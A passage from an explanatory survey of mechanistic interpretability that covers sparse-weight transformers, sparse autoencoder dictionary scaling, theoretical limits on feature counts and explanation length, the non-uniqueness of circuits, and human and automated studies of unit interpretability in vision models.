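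Drori concludes that the flaw is in the pruning, not in the idea of sparse training. Nobody yet knows whether sparse models would keep their advantage if the pruning also had to preserve how the model works.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single nonzero weight has a short explanation that holds across all the text a model handles, not just on a chosen task.

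For each weight in a sample from the MLP layers, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote about 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". A rule passed if it met three conditions:

- Restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance.
- Restoring it only everywhere else recovered at most 25%.
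- The rule applied to no more than half of the text.

In the strictest version of the test, the rule also had to work reliably on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Zero weights | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Python code | about 99% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, stories, sparse | about 98% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, stories, dense | none | 13.2% | 1.5% |
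| Pythia-70M, general text | none | 12.0% | 0.4% |

(The percentages cover nonzero weights only. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%.)

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. The sparse one had about six times the other's share of interpretable weights. But even in the best model, 85% of the surviving weights failed the strict test. Some of them may have explanations that these rules can't express, because the rules mostly check a token and its neighbors. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

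Explaining a model one weight at a time can produce a long list. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers, so "detects digits" describes it in two words. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a separate rule for each of its nine nonzero input weights, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Such a list has one entry per nonzero weight, so its length depends on L0, not on the total parameter count.

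### From sparse models to dense and larger ones

Because sparse training takes so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before every attention and MLP layer. They trained for accurate conversion and for good predictions when the computation began in one model and finished in the other.

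The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the type of quote from double to single, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. A similar edit to a signal for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

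If bridges work, a short circuit in the sparse model could explain a dense model's behavior, but only if both models compute it in similar ways. The evidence for this is mixed:

- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention in an already trained GPT-2 model sparse. The new circuits overlapped with the old ones by about 40–50%, so training had partly reorganized the computation.
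- Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers with 416 million parameters in total to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The connections in their dense and 75%-sparse models overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. The overlap in attention heads was high or low depending on how the researchers broke ties between equally important heads.

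Sheng and Fu's 75%-sparse model has roughly 100 million nonzero weights, more than the tens of millions at which OpenAI's team had difficulty. But the model learned only a narrow, artificial task, so it doesn't show that a general language model of that size would stay interpretable.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained dense model and approximates each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. Each unit between the two matrices then connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs, and can serve as a node in a circuit.

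They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights. After some retraining, the converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained using OpenAI's method with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training that model, not counting the text used to train GPT-2 itself. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits with similar numbers of edges. On the other two, ablating the circuits found in the model trained with OpenAI's method hardly hurt its performance, so those circuits' sizes mean little.

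Yan and colleagues also applied the method to models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they replaced only one matrix in each of these larger models. Their circuits had fewer edges than those from competing methods. They compared methods within each model and did not compare circuit sizes between small and large models, so the evidence that wider sparse models have smaller circuits still comes from OpenAI's small Python models.

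## Feature dictionaries for whole language models

A circuit covers one task, and nobody has a list of all the tasks a language model can do. Many researchers therefore try to build a dictionary of features that lists everything a model represents. Unlike training a model with mostly zero weights, this method works on ordinary models that are already trained. The number of entries in the dictionary seems a natural measure of the length of a global explanation, and several studies have compared dictionaries for models of different sizes.

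### More features than dimensions

A model's activations don't have a separate number for each feature. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that stores two features in a single number, h. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and h is the first feature minus the second. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second.

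This method fails only when both features are present, because 1 − 1 = 0 gives the same value as when neither is present. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, both are present in one of every 10,000 inputs on average, and the method explains 99% of each feature's variance. A weighted sum without the ReLU would explain at most half.

Three features can fit into two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is present, it can be recovered exactly. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out, and no method can tell the result from an empty input. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning only a few features are present at a time.

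### Building the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few dictionary entries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI study, describe the standard version. It takes a list of activations x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The list z has one number for each dictionary entry, which is zero if the entry is inactive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active entries, each multiplied by its number in z. Training minimizes

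loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the numbers in z multiplied by a constant λ, which discourages the autoencoder from using many entries at once.

Suppose x has two dimensions and the dictionary has three entries, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions, the biases are zero and λ is 0.1. For x = (2, 0.1), the encoder calculates 2, −0.91 and −1.09, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. The reconstruction is (2, 0), so the squared error is 0.01, the penalty is 0.2 and the loss is 0.21.

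An output of 1.95 instead of 2 would give a slightly lower loss, 0.2075, so the penalty makes the autoencoder understate how strong features are. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest numbers in z. This also lets them use the same number of active entries for every model.

Researchers then work out what an entry means, mostly from the inputs that activate it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The entry responded to text in several languages and to images.

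### Dictionary size and model size

Gao and colleagues compared models of increasing size, up to GPT-4, that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active entries, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Adding entries to the dictionary also reduced the error more slowly in larger models.

They fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, as a share of the error from always predicting the average activation. For 32 active entries and D entries in total, it simplifies to

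error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49/D^0.163

A dictionary with a million entries would leave an error of about 36%, and one with 16 million about 30%. If the formula held at every size, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave an error of 20%.

Their largest GPT-4 dictionary had 16 million entries. Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million entries, but only 12 million of them still activated at all. The team thought it was probably still "orders of magnitude short" of a complete set.

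More recent work on open models gives exact figures. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained dictionaries of about 32,000 entries, with 32 active, on layers near the middle of three Qwen3 models. These explained 79.6% of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter one. On one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, they also varied the size of the dictionary:

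| Entries | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 72.0% |

If doubling the dictionary improved the result for Qwen3-8B about as much as it did for Llama, Qwen3-8B would need a dictionary four to eight times as large to match Qwen3-1.7B, and it has about five times as many parameters. This is a rough guess, because the gains were measured on a different model and each figure comes from a single training run. The variance explained also depends on the layer, and differed by about three percentage points between three layers of Llama. Activations in Qwen3-8B have twice as many dimensions as in Qwen3-1.7B, so there is more to reconstruct whether or not the larger model has more features.

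Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested how well dictionaries separate pieces of knowledge. They taught four models facts about invented authors, then suppressed the entries most specific to one author. Their selectivity score divides the harm to the model's knowledge of that author by the harm to its knowledge of the others:

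| Model | Parameters | Selectivity with 4,000 entries | Selectivity with 64,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 3.08 | 6.06 |

The larger dictionary helped the two largest models most and didn't help the smallest, perhaps because it has less to separate. In GPT-2 Small, about 96% of the entries active for either the chosen author or the others were active for both, whatever the dictionary's size. In Llama, this overlap fell from 94% to 33% with the larger dictionary. But Hatua and colleagues used one artificial task and didn't match the dictionaries for reconstruction error.

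All these results suggest that larger models need larger dictionaries, but they don't show how much larger. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so researchers could now compare how large a dictionary each model needs.

### What the number of entries measures

Researchers choose the number of entries in a dictionary before training it. For ordinary dense models, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses 16 times as many entries as the model has dimensions, which gives 32,000 entries for Qwen3-1.7B and 80,000 for Qwen3.5-27B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, it provides one set of dictionaries with 32,000 entries each and another with 128,000 each.

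Counting the entries in use doesn't solve the problem. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that feature count rises with model size across four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. But more than 97% of the entries were in use in every model, so the counts mostly reflect how many entries the researchers provided.

These dictionaries are also very long when measured in numbers. For Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* has 64,000 entries for each of 36 layers, and each entry needs 4,096 numbers in the encoder and as many in the decoder. That is about 19 billion numbers, more than twice as many as the model has. The dictionary describes the model in more useful terms without compressing it.

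As a dictionary grows, its features tend to split. A small dictionary might have one entry for French text, while a larger one has separate entries for French recipes, French news and French poetry. The list gets longer even though the model hasn't changed. In a related problem called absorption, a specific entry partly takes over from a general one. The entry for French might then stay inactive on French recipes, so "French text" would no longer describe it correctly.

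He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the outputs of attention layers in Qwen3-1.7B with a dictionary's reconstructions of them and measured how well the model still predicted text. With the same number of active entries, the results were less stable for a dictionary of 65,000 entries than for one of 16,000. The researchers suggest splitting and absorption as the cause but didn't test this.

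Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation could reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active entry, yet reveal no structure. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't always mean a better explanation.

Some features may also have more than one dimension, like the circles on which modular-addition networks place numbers. A dictionary can only approximate a circle with separate directions, and each added direction improves the approximation slightly. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that a single circle could use dozens of directions before the loss stopped improving.

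They then modeled how an autoencoder would divide its entries between such features and rare but simple ones. In the model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature with n entries falls as 1/n^β. If β is less than α, giving more entries to common curved features eventually reduces the loss more than discovering rare features does. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

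Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When the points in their tests also varied in distance from the center, the autoencoders stopped adding entries early. If features in language models have this shape, curves may not be a serious problem.

Finally, the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct may contain important features. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-entry dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary recovered 98.2% of the performance by another common measure, but the baseline for that measure is setting all the activations to zero, which does enormous damage. A complete list of GPT-4's features would have to include whatever accounts for the lost performance.

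### How many features a network can compute

Mathematical results can limit the number of features without relying on any dictionary, but the limit doesn't come from storage. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so even a modest layer can store an enormous number of features if few are present at once.

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing new features requires a much larger network. In one of their tasks, a network receives features that are each present or absent and has to compute F new ones. Each new feature is present when both features in a particular pair of the old ones are present, as "question in French" combines "question" and "French". The same architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of F pairs by changing only its parameters.

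The basic argument is a count. Even if the set of pairs is fixed, they have F! possible orders (F × (F − 1) × … × 1), and each order requires different parameters. Telling F! cases apart takes log₂(F!) bits, or about F(log₂F − 1.44). A million new features therefore need at least 18.5 million bits of parameters. With 16 bits per parameter, the same formula gives these ceilings:

| Parameters | Most features the network can compute |
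|---|---|
| 1 billion | about 580 million |
| 10 billion | about 5.2 billion |
| 100 billion | about 47 billion |

Ten times as many parameters raise the ceiling about ninefold. This simple version assumes that the network never makes a mistake, but Adler and Shavit show that the required number of bits grows at least in proportion to F log F even if the network sometimes makes mistakes. They also construct networks that need only about F(log F)² parameters, ignoring constant factors, so networks can nearly reach the ceiling.

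A network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers can compute at most about n²/log n features, ignoring constants. For 4,096 neurons per layer, that is about 1.4 million, far fewer than the network could store.

Adler and Shavit conclude that parameter count is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. Their proof supports this for the maximum number of features a network can compute, but a network may compute far fewer. The modular-addition networks with about 1.2 million weights computed only a few frequencies.

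A network can also exceed these numbers if its features follow a pattern. Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to an architecture that can learn any list of pairs, not to one particular function. They describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that computes every possible pair in a single layer, whose width grows only roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. With 1,000 input features, there are 499,500 pairs. The network doesn't need parameters to specify which pairs to compute, and an explanation doesn't need to list them, because "all pairs" describes them completely. So the bound limits how many unrelated features a network can compute, which are the ones an explanation has to list individually.

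These constructions show what is possible, but training may not produce them. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over networks that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) first found that these networks did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to a flaw in the task, and it disappeared when they removed the flaw.

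Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the corrected task with a loss based on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. That network did spread its computation over shared neurons, with five to seven neurons used for each feature and 10 to 12 features sharing each neuron. A network trained with the usual squared error handled only half of the features. How close a network comes to the ceiling can therefore depend on its training as well as its size.

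### Total features and active features

The number of features active on one input may grow at a different rate from the total number of features. Shi and colleagues give a formula for how wide a layer must be for a single weighted sum to read each feature accurately, whichever k features are active. The required width grows nearly with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the total. Doubling the width would therefore allow about 1.4 times as many active features if the total stayed the same. If k stayed the same, the total could be squared, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. More complex ways of reading the features need a width roughly proportional to k, so doubling the width would allow about twice as many active features.

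In two studies, dictionaries with more active entries explained considerably more of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two dictionaries for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with 16,000 entries. The one with about 38 active entries left 22.6% of the variance unexplained, and the one with about 76 left 18.6%. On Llama-3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues found that a dictionary with about 100 active entries explained 76% of the variance, compared with 68% for one of the same size with 32. Their two dictionaries used different activation functions, which may account for part of the difference, but the gain was about twice what they got from quadrupling the number of entries.

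A larger model might therefore need more active entries, a larger dictionary or both. The comparisons of OpenAI's models and the Qwen3 models fixed the number of active entries at 32, so they can't show whether larger models have more features active at once.

If the number of active entries stays the same, the explanation of a single input grows much more slowly than the dictionary. Naming 32 active entries takes about 480 bits with a dictionary of 32,000 entries and about 768 bits with one of 16 million. A dictionary about 500 times as long therefore makes the explanation only 60% longer.

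## How short an explanation can be, and how many there are

We measure the length of rules, circuits and feature dictionaries in different units, but some limits hold for every kind of explanation if we measure its length in bits.

### The weights and the shortest program

If a network has N parameters of b bits each, a list of its weights plus a short program for using them describes it completely in about bN bits. For a billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 2 gigabytes. Nobody would learn much from reading this description, but it reproduces every output, so the shortest exact explanation can't be longer.

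If a fixed procedure can work out a network's outputs from an explanation, the explanation can't be shorter, apart from a constant, than the shortest program that computes the same function. This is because the explanation is itself a program. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) introduces the length of the shortest program as the function's Kolmogorov complexity. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a constant. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves the equivalent result that any explanation simpler than the shortest program must be wrong about at least one input, and possibly only one.

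A network's parameter count sets only an upper limit on the length of the explanation it needs. For example, parity and the repeated tent map each have a one-line program, however large the network that computes them.

No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every function. Finding a program sets an upper limit on that length, but failing to find a shorter one proves nothing. Counting shows that a random list of weights can rarely be shortened much. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one list in 1,000 can be shortened by that much. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) calls a much shorter equivalent algorithm a strong form of explainability and describes such counting arguments as particularly relevant to large networks. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and many different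 lists of weights compute the same function.

### What an exact explanation has to include

*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies the floor to explanations that have to work without the original network. Such an explanation must take inputs, produce outputs and let people check that the outputs are right. The paper proves that any exact, verifiable explanation of a finite record of inputs and outputs can be turned into a program that reproduces the record, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

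This length includes everything needed to use the explanation: decoders that translate its terms, selectors that determine which local rule applies, corrections for the cases it gets wrong, and a certificate for checking it. For example, the spam filter from the first section flags 5% of messages. The explanation "It never flags anything" takes 184 bits at 8 bits per character. To make it exact for a million messages, we have to identify the 50,000 it gets wrong. If these follow no pattern, listing them takes about 286,000 bits. If they are all the messages that contain the word "lottery", one more sentence is enough. Approximate explanations save space only if their errors are easy to describe, and local ones only if it is easy to describe where each applies.

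The paper's experiments on various models showed large gaps in size between the visible explanation and the full package. With feature dictionaries, for example, naming the active features takes only a few hundred bits, but the dictionaries that define them can contain more numbers than the model itself. The paper recommends that researchers "report the whole ledger".

Circuits can also seem smaller than they are. Makou and colleagues point out that most studies that test a circuit leave on all of its parts' outgoing connections, including those outside the circuit. In their tests, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with leaving on only the circuit's connections.

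Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the floor to the AI's task. They prove that, apart from small terms,

length of an exact explanation ≥ complexity of the answers − the AI's surprise

The complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the desired answer when given the question. The surprise is the average number of bits needed to encode that answer using the AI's predictions, so a better AI has lower surprise. If the complexity is 1,000 bits and the surprise is 300, an exact explanation needs at least about 700 bits, however many parameters the AI has.

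They conclude that when the environment is complex and performance is good, an explanation can't be both interpretable and completely faithful, and they recommend giving up complete faithfulness. But this inequality can't show that the explanation must be very long. One can always describe an answer by writing it out, so the complexity is never much more than the length of an answer. For a chatbot whose answers fill a page, the minimum explanation length that the inequality guarantees is therefore at most about a page.

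### Memorized labels and short rules

The gap between the lower and upper limits on an explanation's length depends on what the network has learned. Suppose we label a million images "yes" or "no" at random, and a network memorizes all the labels. Anyone who had the images and an exact description of the network could recover the labels, so the description must contain about a million bits. If the labels instead follow a short rule, such as "yes if the image is mostly dark", a network with the same architecture might need only a few dozen words. But a trained network rarely follows such a rule perfectly, and an exact explanation has to include its mistakes, so the explanation may be this short only if it can leave them out.

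Networks seem to favor simple functions even before training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes research in which most random settings of the weights produced functions of low complexity. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. If the probability halves with every added bit, a function that is 20 bits more complex is about a million times less likely. The strength of this bias depends on how the network is set up, and it is weaker in what researchers call the chaotic regime.

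The amount of training data also matters, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest total description of its data:

total bits = bits for the rule + number of examples × bits wasted per example

Suppose a network has to distinguish water birds from land birds. The rule "water in the background means a water bird" might take 100 bits and waste 0.5 bits per photo, because it is sometimes wrong. A rule about the bird's body might take 1,000 bits and waste 0.1 bits per photo. For 1,000 photos, the totals are 600 and 1,100 bits, so the background rule is better. For 10,000 photos, they are 5,100 and 2,000 bits, so the body rule is better. The totals are equal at 2,250 photos.

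Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The networks had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and could use its shape, its color or a watermark. As the amount of data increased, the networks switched from relying on one feature to another in the order the theory predicts. More data can therefore lead to a longer explanation even if the architecture stays the same.

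Simplicity is also a popular explanation for why large networks do well on new data, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that this explanation has a gap. Classical theory proves a connection between good generalization and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of individual models, for which the paper finds no such proof. Trained networks could still be simple, since the objection is to using simplicity to explain why they generalize.

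### Fewer bits for larger models

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, measured how many bits it takes to describe language and image models of different sizes. Rounding the weights doesn't reveal whether a large model has learned something simple, because even at one bit per weight the file grows with the model. They instead record how to recreate the model by training it:

1. A "student" model starts from known weights and generates many possible batches of training data, using a random number generator with a known starting value.
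2. A "teacher" model, which has trained on real data, determines which batch to accept.
3. The file records only the number of the accepted batch, and the student trains on that batch.

Anyone with the file can repeat the student's training without the teacher. If the student and teacher make nearly the same predictions, almost any batch is acceptable, and recording the choice takes very few bits. If only about one batch in eight is acceptable, recording the choice takes about three bits. The length of the file therefore depends on how much the student had to learn from the teacher, not on how many parameters the student has.

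Qiu and colleagues found that among models with the same loss, larger models had shorter files, even though they had up to about a hundred times as many parameters. An ensemble of eight models, which averages their predictions, also had a shorter file than a single model with the same loss.

Developers usually train larger models on more data to get a lower loss. At a standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the files took up about one bit per parameter. This figure fell as the models grew, so the total length increased more slowly than the parameter count. A larger model therefore has a shorter description than a smaller one if both do the same job equally well, but usually a longer one if it has learned more.

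File length also depended heavily on the kind of data. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens of each kind, using each token only once. The files were short for random strings, which the model could neither predict nor memorize from a single pass, longer for images and longest for text. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of text, its file kept growing, but the guarantee on its performance on new text was best after about one pass. That guarantee comes from a theorem that limits the error on new data if the file is short compared with the training data. By this measure, at least, an individual model's simplicity is provably linked to its generalization.

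These lengths are upper limits, and better methods might find shorter files:

- The file never gets shorter when a model forgets something it learned earlier.
- Recreating a larger model takes more computation, which Qiu and colleagues think is part of the reason its file is shorter. They suggest that smaller models might also compress further with more computation.
- The file describes the student, which is only an approximate copy of an ordinarily trained model.

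*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a rougher estimate that needs only a record of a model's training loss. It adds up how far the loss was above its final value throughout training. The paper says this method isn't rigorous, and in Qiu and colleagues' tests it gave considerably larger sizes.

A person could not use any of these files as an explanation. A list of batch numbers shows that a model is simpler than its parameter count suggests, but it does not show what the model has learned.

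### A manual for a ten-terabyte model

Some people who work on AI safety expect a full explanation of a network to be about as long as the network. A 10-terabyte model would then need a manual of about 10 terabytes, as much text as 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Using concepts that people already have might make the manual 100 times shorter, but it would still be as long as 100,000 copies. Software might also write parts of the manual only when somebody asks for them.

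Others reply that the level of detail needed depends on the purpose. Checking a model for deception might require an explanation of only 0.0001% of it, which is 10 megabytes, or about ten copies of *Moby-Dick*. Other AI systems could do much of the reading. Methods that must keep working as the model trains further might need an explanation of nearly all of the model.

The explanation need not be longer than 10 terabytes, and the measurements by Qiu and colleagues suggest that it could be much shorter. Ten terabytes can hold 5 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. At one bit per parameter, the total would be 625 gigabytes, and the number of bits per parameter might be even lower for a network of that size. This extrapolates a long way from models with up to about a billion parameters, though, and an explanation that people could read might be much longer.

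The reply is convincing for many purposes, and it fits Suzuki and Wang's advice to explain only the parts that matter for an application. But whatever selects those parts counts as part of the explanation. To rely on a 10-megabyte explanation of deception, an auditor has to know which parts of the model are involved and have some reason to believe the rest can't deceive in another way. That reason could be short, or it could require examining the whole model. In the compact proofs for small transformers, the parts the explanation left out weakened the guarantee.

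### Many explanations for one network

There can also be more than one valid explanation of the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check nearly every candidate. One of them computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, for example:

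- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Researchers searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for circuits that still gave the right answers after they removed the rest of the network, then for ways to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each had 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit. Second, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed the neurons' values. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match steps to neurons, with at least one for each algorithm.

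They then trained networks with two hidden layers of k neurons on various logic gates:

| Neurons per hidden layer (k) | Parameters | Median number of circuit explanations | Median number of algorithm mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 51 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes. The medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. The true numbers of circuit explanations are higher, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

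The number of explanations is a poor guide to their length. Suppose five neurons are enough for a task and ten others make no difference. Any combination of those ten can join the five, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 valid circuits. An eleventh such neuron doubles the number to 2,048, but the smallest circuit still has five neurons. Identifying one explanation out of 910,000 takes only about 20 bits, compared with about 5 bits for one out of 38.

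Spare capacity seems to be one reason there are so many explanations. When Méloux and colleagues kept the hidden layers at three neurons and trained the network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to a total of four gates.

But if a network has many valid explanations, it's unclear which length to report. In the example with ten idle neurons, the circuits have between 5 and 15 neurons. We could report the smallest, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also found that simplicity wasn't enough to single out one explanation in their experiments.

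The same problem occurs in real language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 repeatedly for circuits that identify indirect objects, and penalized each search for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two of the circuits had only 4.1% of their combined edges in common, yet both always preferred the correct name:

| Circuit in GPT-2 | Edges | Accuracy |
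|---|---|---|
| First of the two | 1,158 | 100% |
| Second of the two | 1,289 | 100% |
| Average of 20 searches | about 929 | 99.6% |
| Core of edges that the circuits share | 11 | over 90% |
| Smallest circuit | 3 | 86.7% |

The circuit for this task has from 3 to 1,289 edges, depending on the search and the required accuracy. The smallest one may rely on the shortcut of avoiding repeated words, which would work well because the wrong name appears twice in every sentence. None of that circuit's three edges is essential, since the full model still got at least 99.8% of the examples right when the researchers removed any one of them.

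Chen and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms for the same task are active in the model at once. Makou and colleagues interpret their varied circuits as samples of a single mechanism. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a mechanism. GPT-2 has many for this task if a mechanism is a set of edges, but if it is an algorithm, one short description might cover all of those sets, though neither study shows that it does.

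How often an explanation is non-unique may depend on the model's confidence in its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models as they answered questions. Alternative circuits were common when confidence was low and became less common when it was high.

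## Whether people find larger networks harder to interpret

People who use parameter count as a proxy for interpretability usually mean that larger networks are harder to understand, not that their explanations need more bits. The main experiments with human participants used image classifiers, because people can look at pictures and judge what a part of the network responds to.

### Guessing which image activates a unit

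Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine image classifiers. They had two reasons to think scale might make models easier to interpret. A larger model has more units, so it has less need to use one unit for several features, and models trained on more images make decisions more like people's.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. If the strongly activating images all contain feathers, and the new images show a parrot and a car, the parrot is the better guess. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing gives 50%.

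The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training data ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. The researchers picked 84 random units from each model and had 30 people judge each unit. People were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models weren't statistically significant. Neither more parameters nor more training data raised the scores. People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest.

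In another version, the examples were synthetic images that an algorithm generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. These helped people less than photographs did, and people's scores with them tended to be lower for more accurate models.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect of size. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. The models differed in architecture and training as well as size.

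A score of 80% also overstates how well people understand the units. The two new images came from the extremes of each unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images, scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. They tested only two models this way, both ResNet-50s, so people might still score higher or lower on the harder task with a larger model.

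Depth within a network made little difference either. Units in late layers were about as easy to interpret as units in early ones, except in the two models trained on 400 million images, where units in later layers were easier.

### 835 models and an automated judge

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that matches the new images to the examples by visual similarity. Its average scores for the models correlated with the human averages at 0.98. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in the human data allowed. The program also correctly predicted which untested units in two models would be easiest and hardest for new participants.

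The researchers then scored more than 70 million units from 835 models. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. The same trade-off appeared during training, when accuracy changes but the parameter count doesn't. This suggests that the decline depends more on what a network has learned than on its size. A layer's width and position in the network also influenced the scores.

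### A flaw in the task

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can score above chance on this task without understanding the unit. The researchers replaced the nine strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Participants could still rule out the new image that looked like the weakly activating examples.

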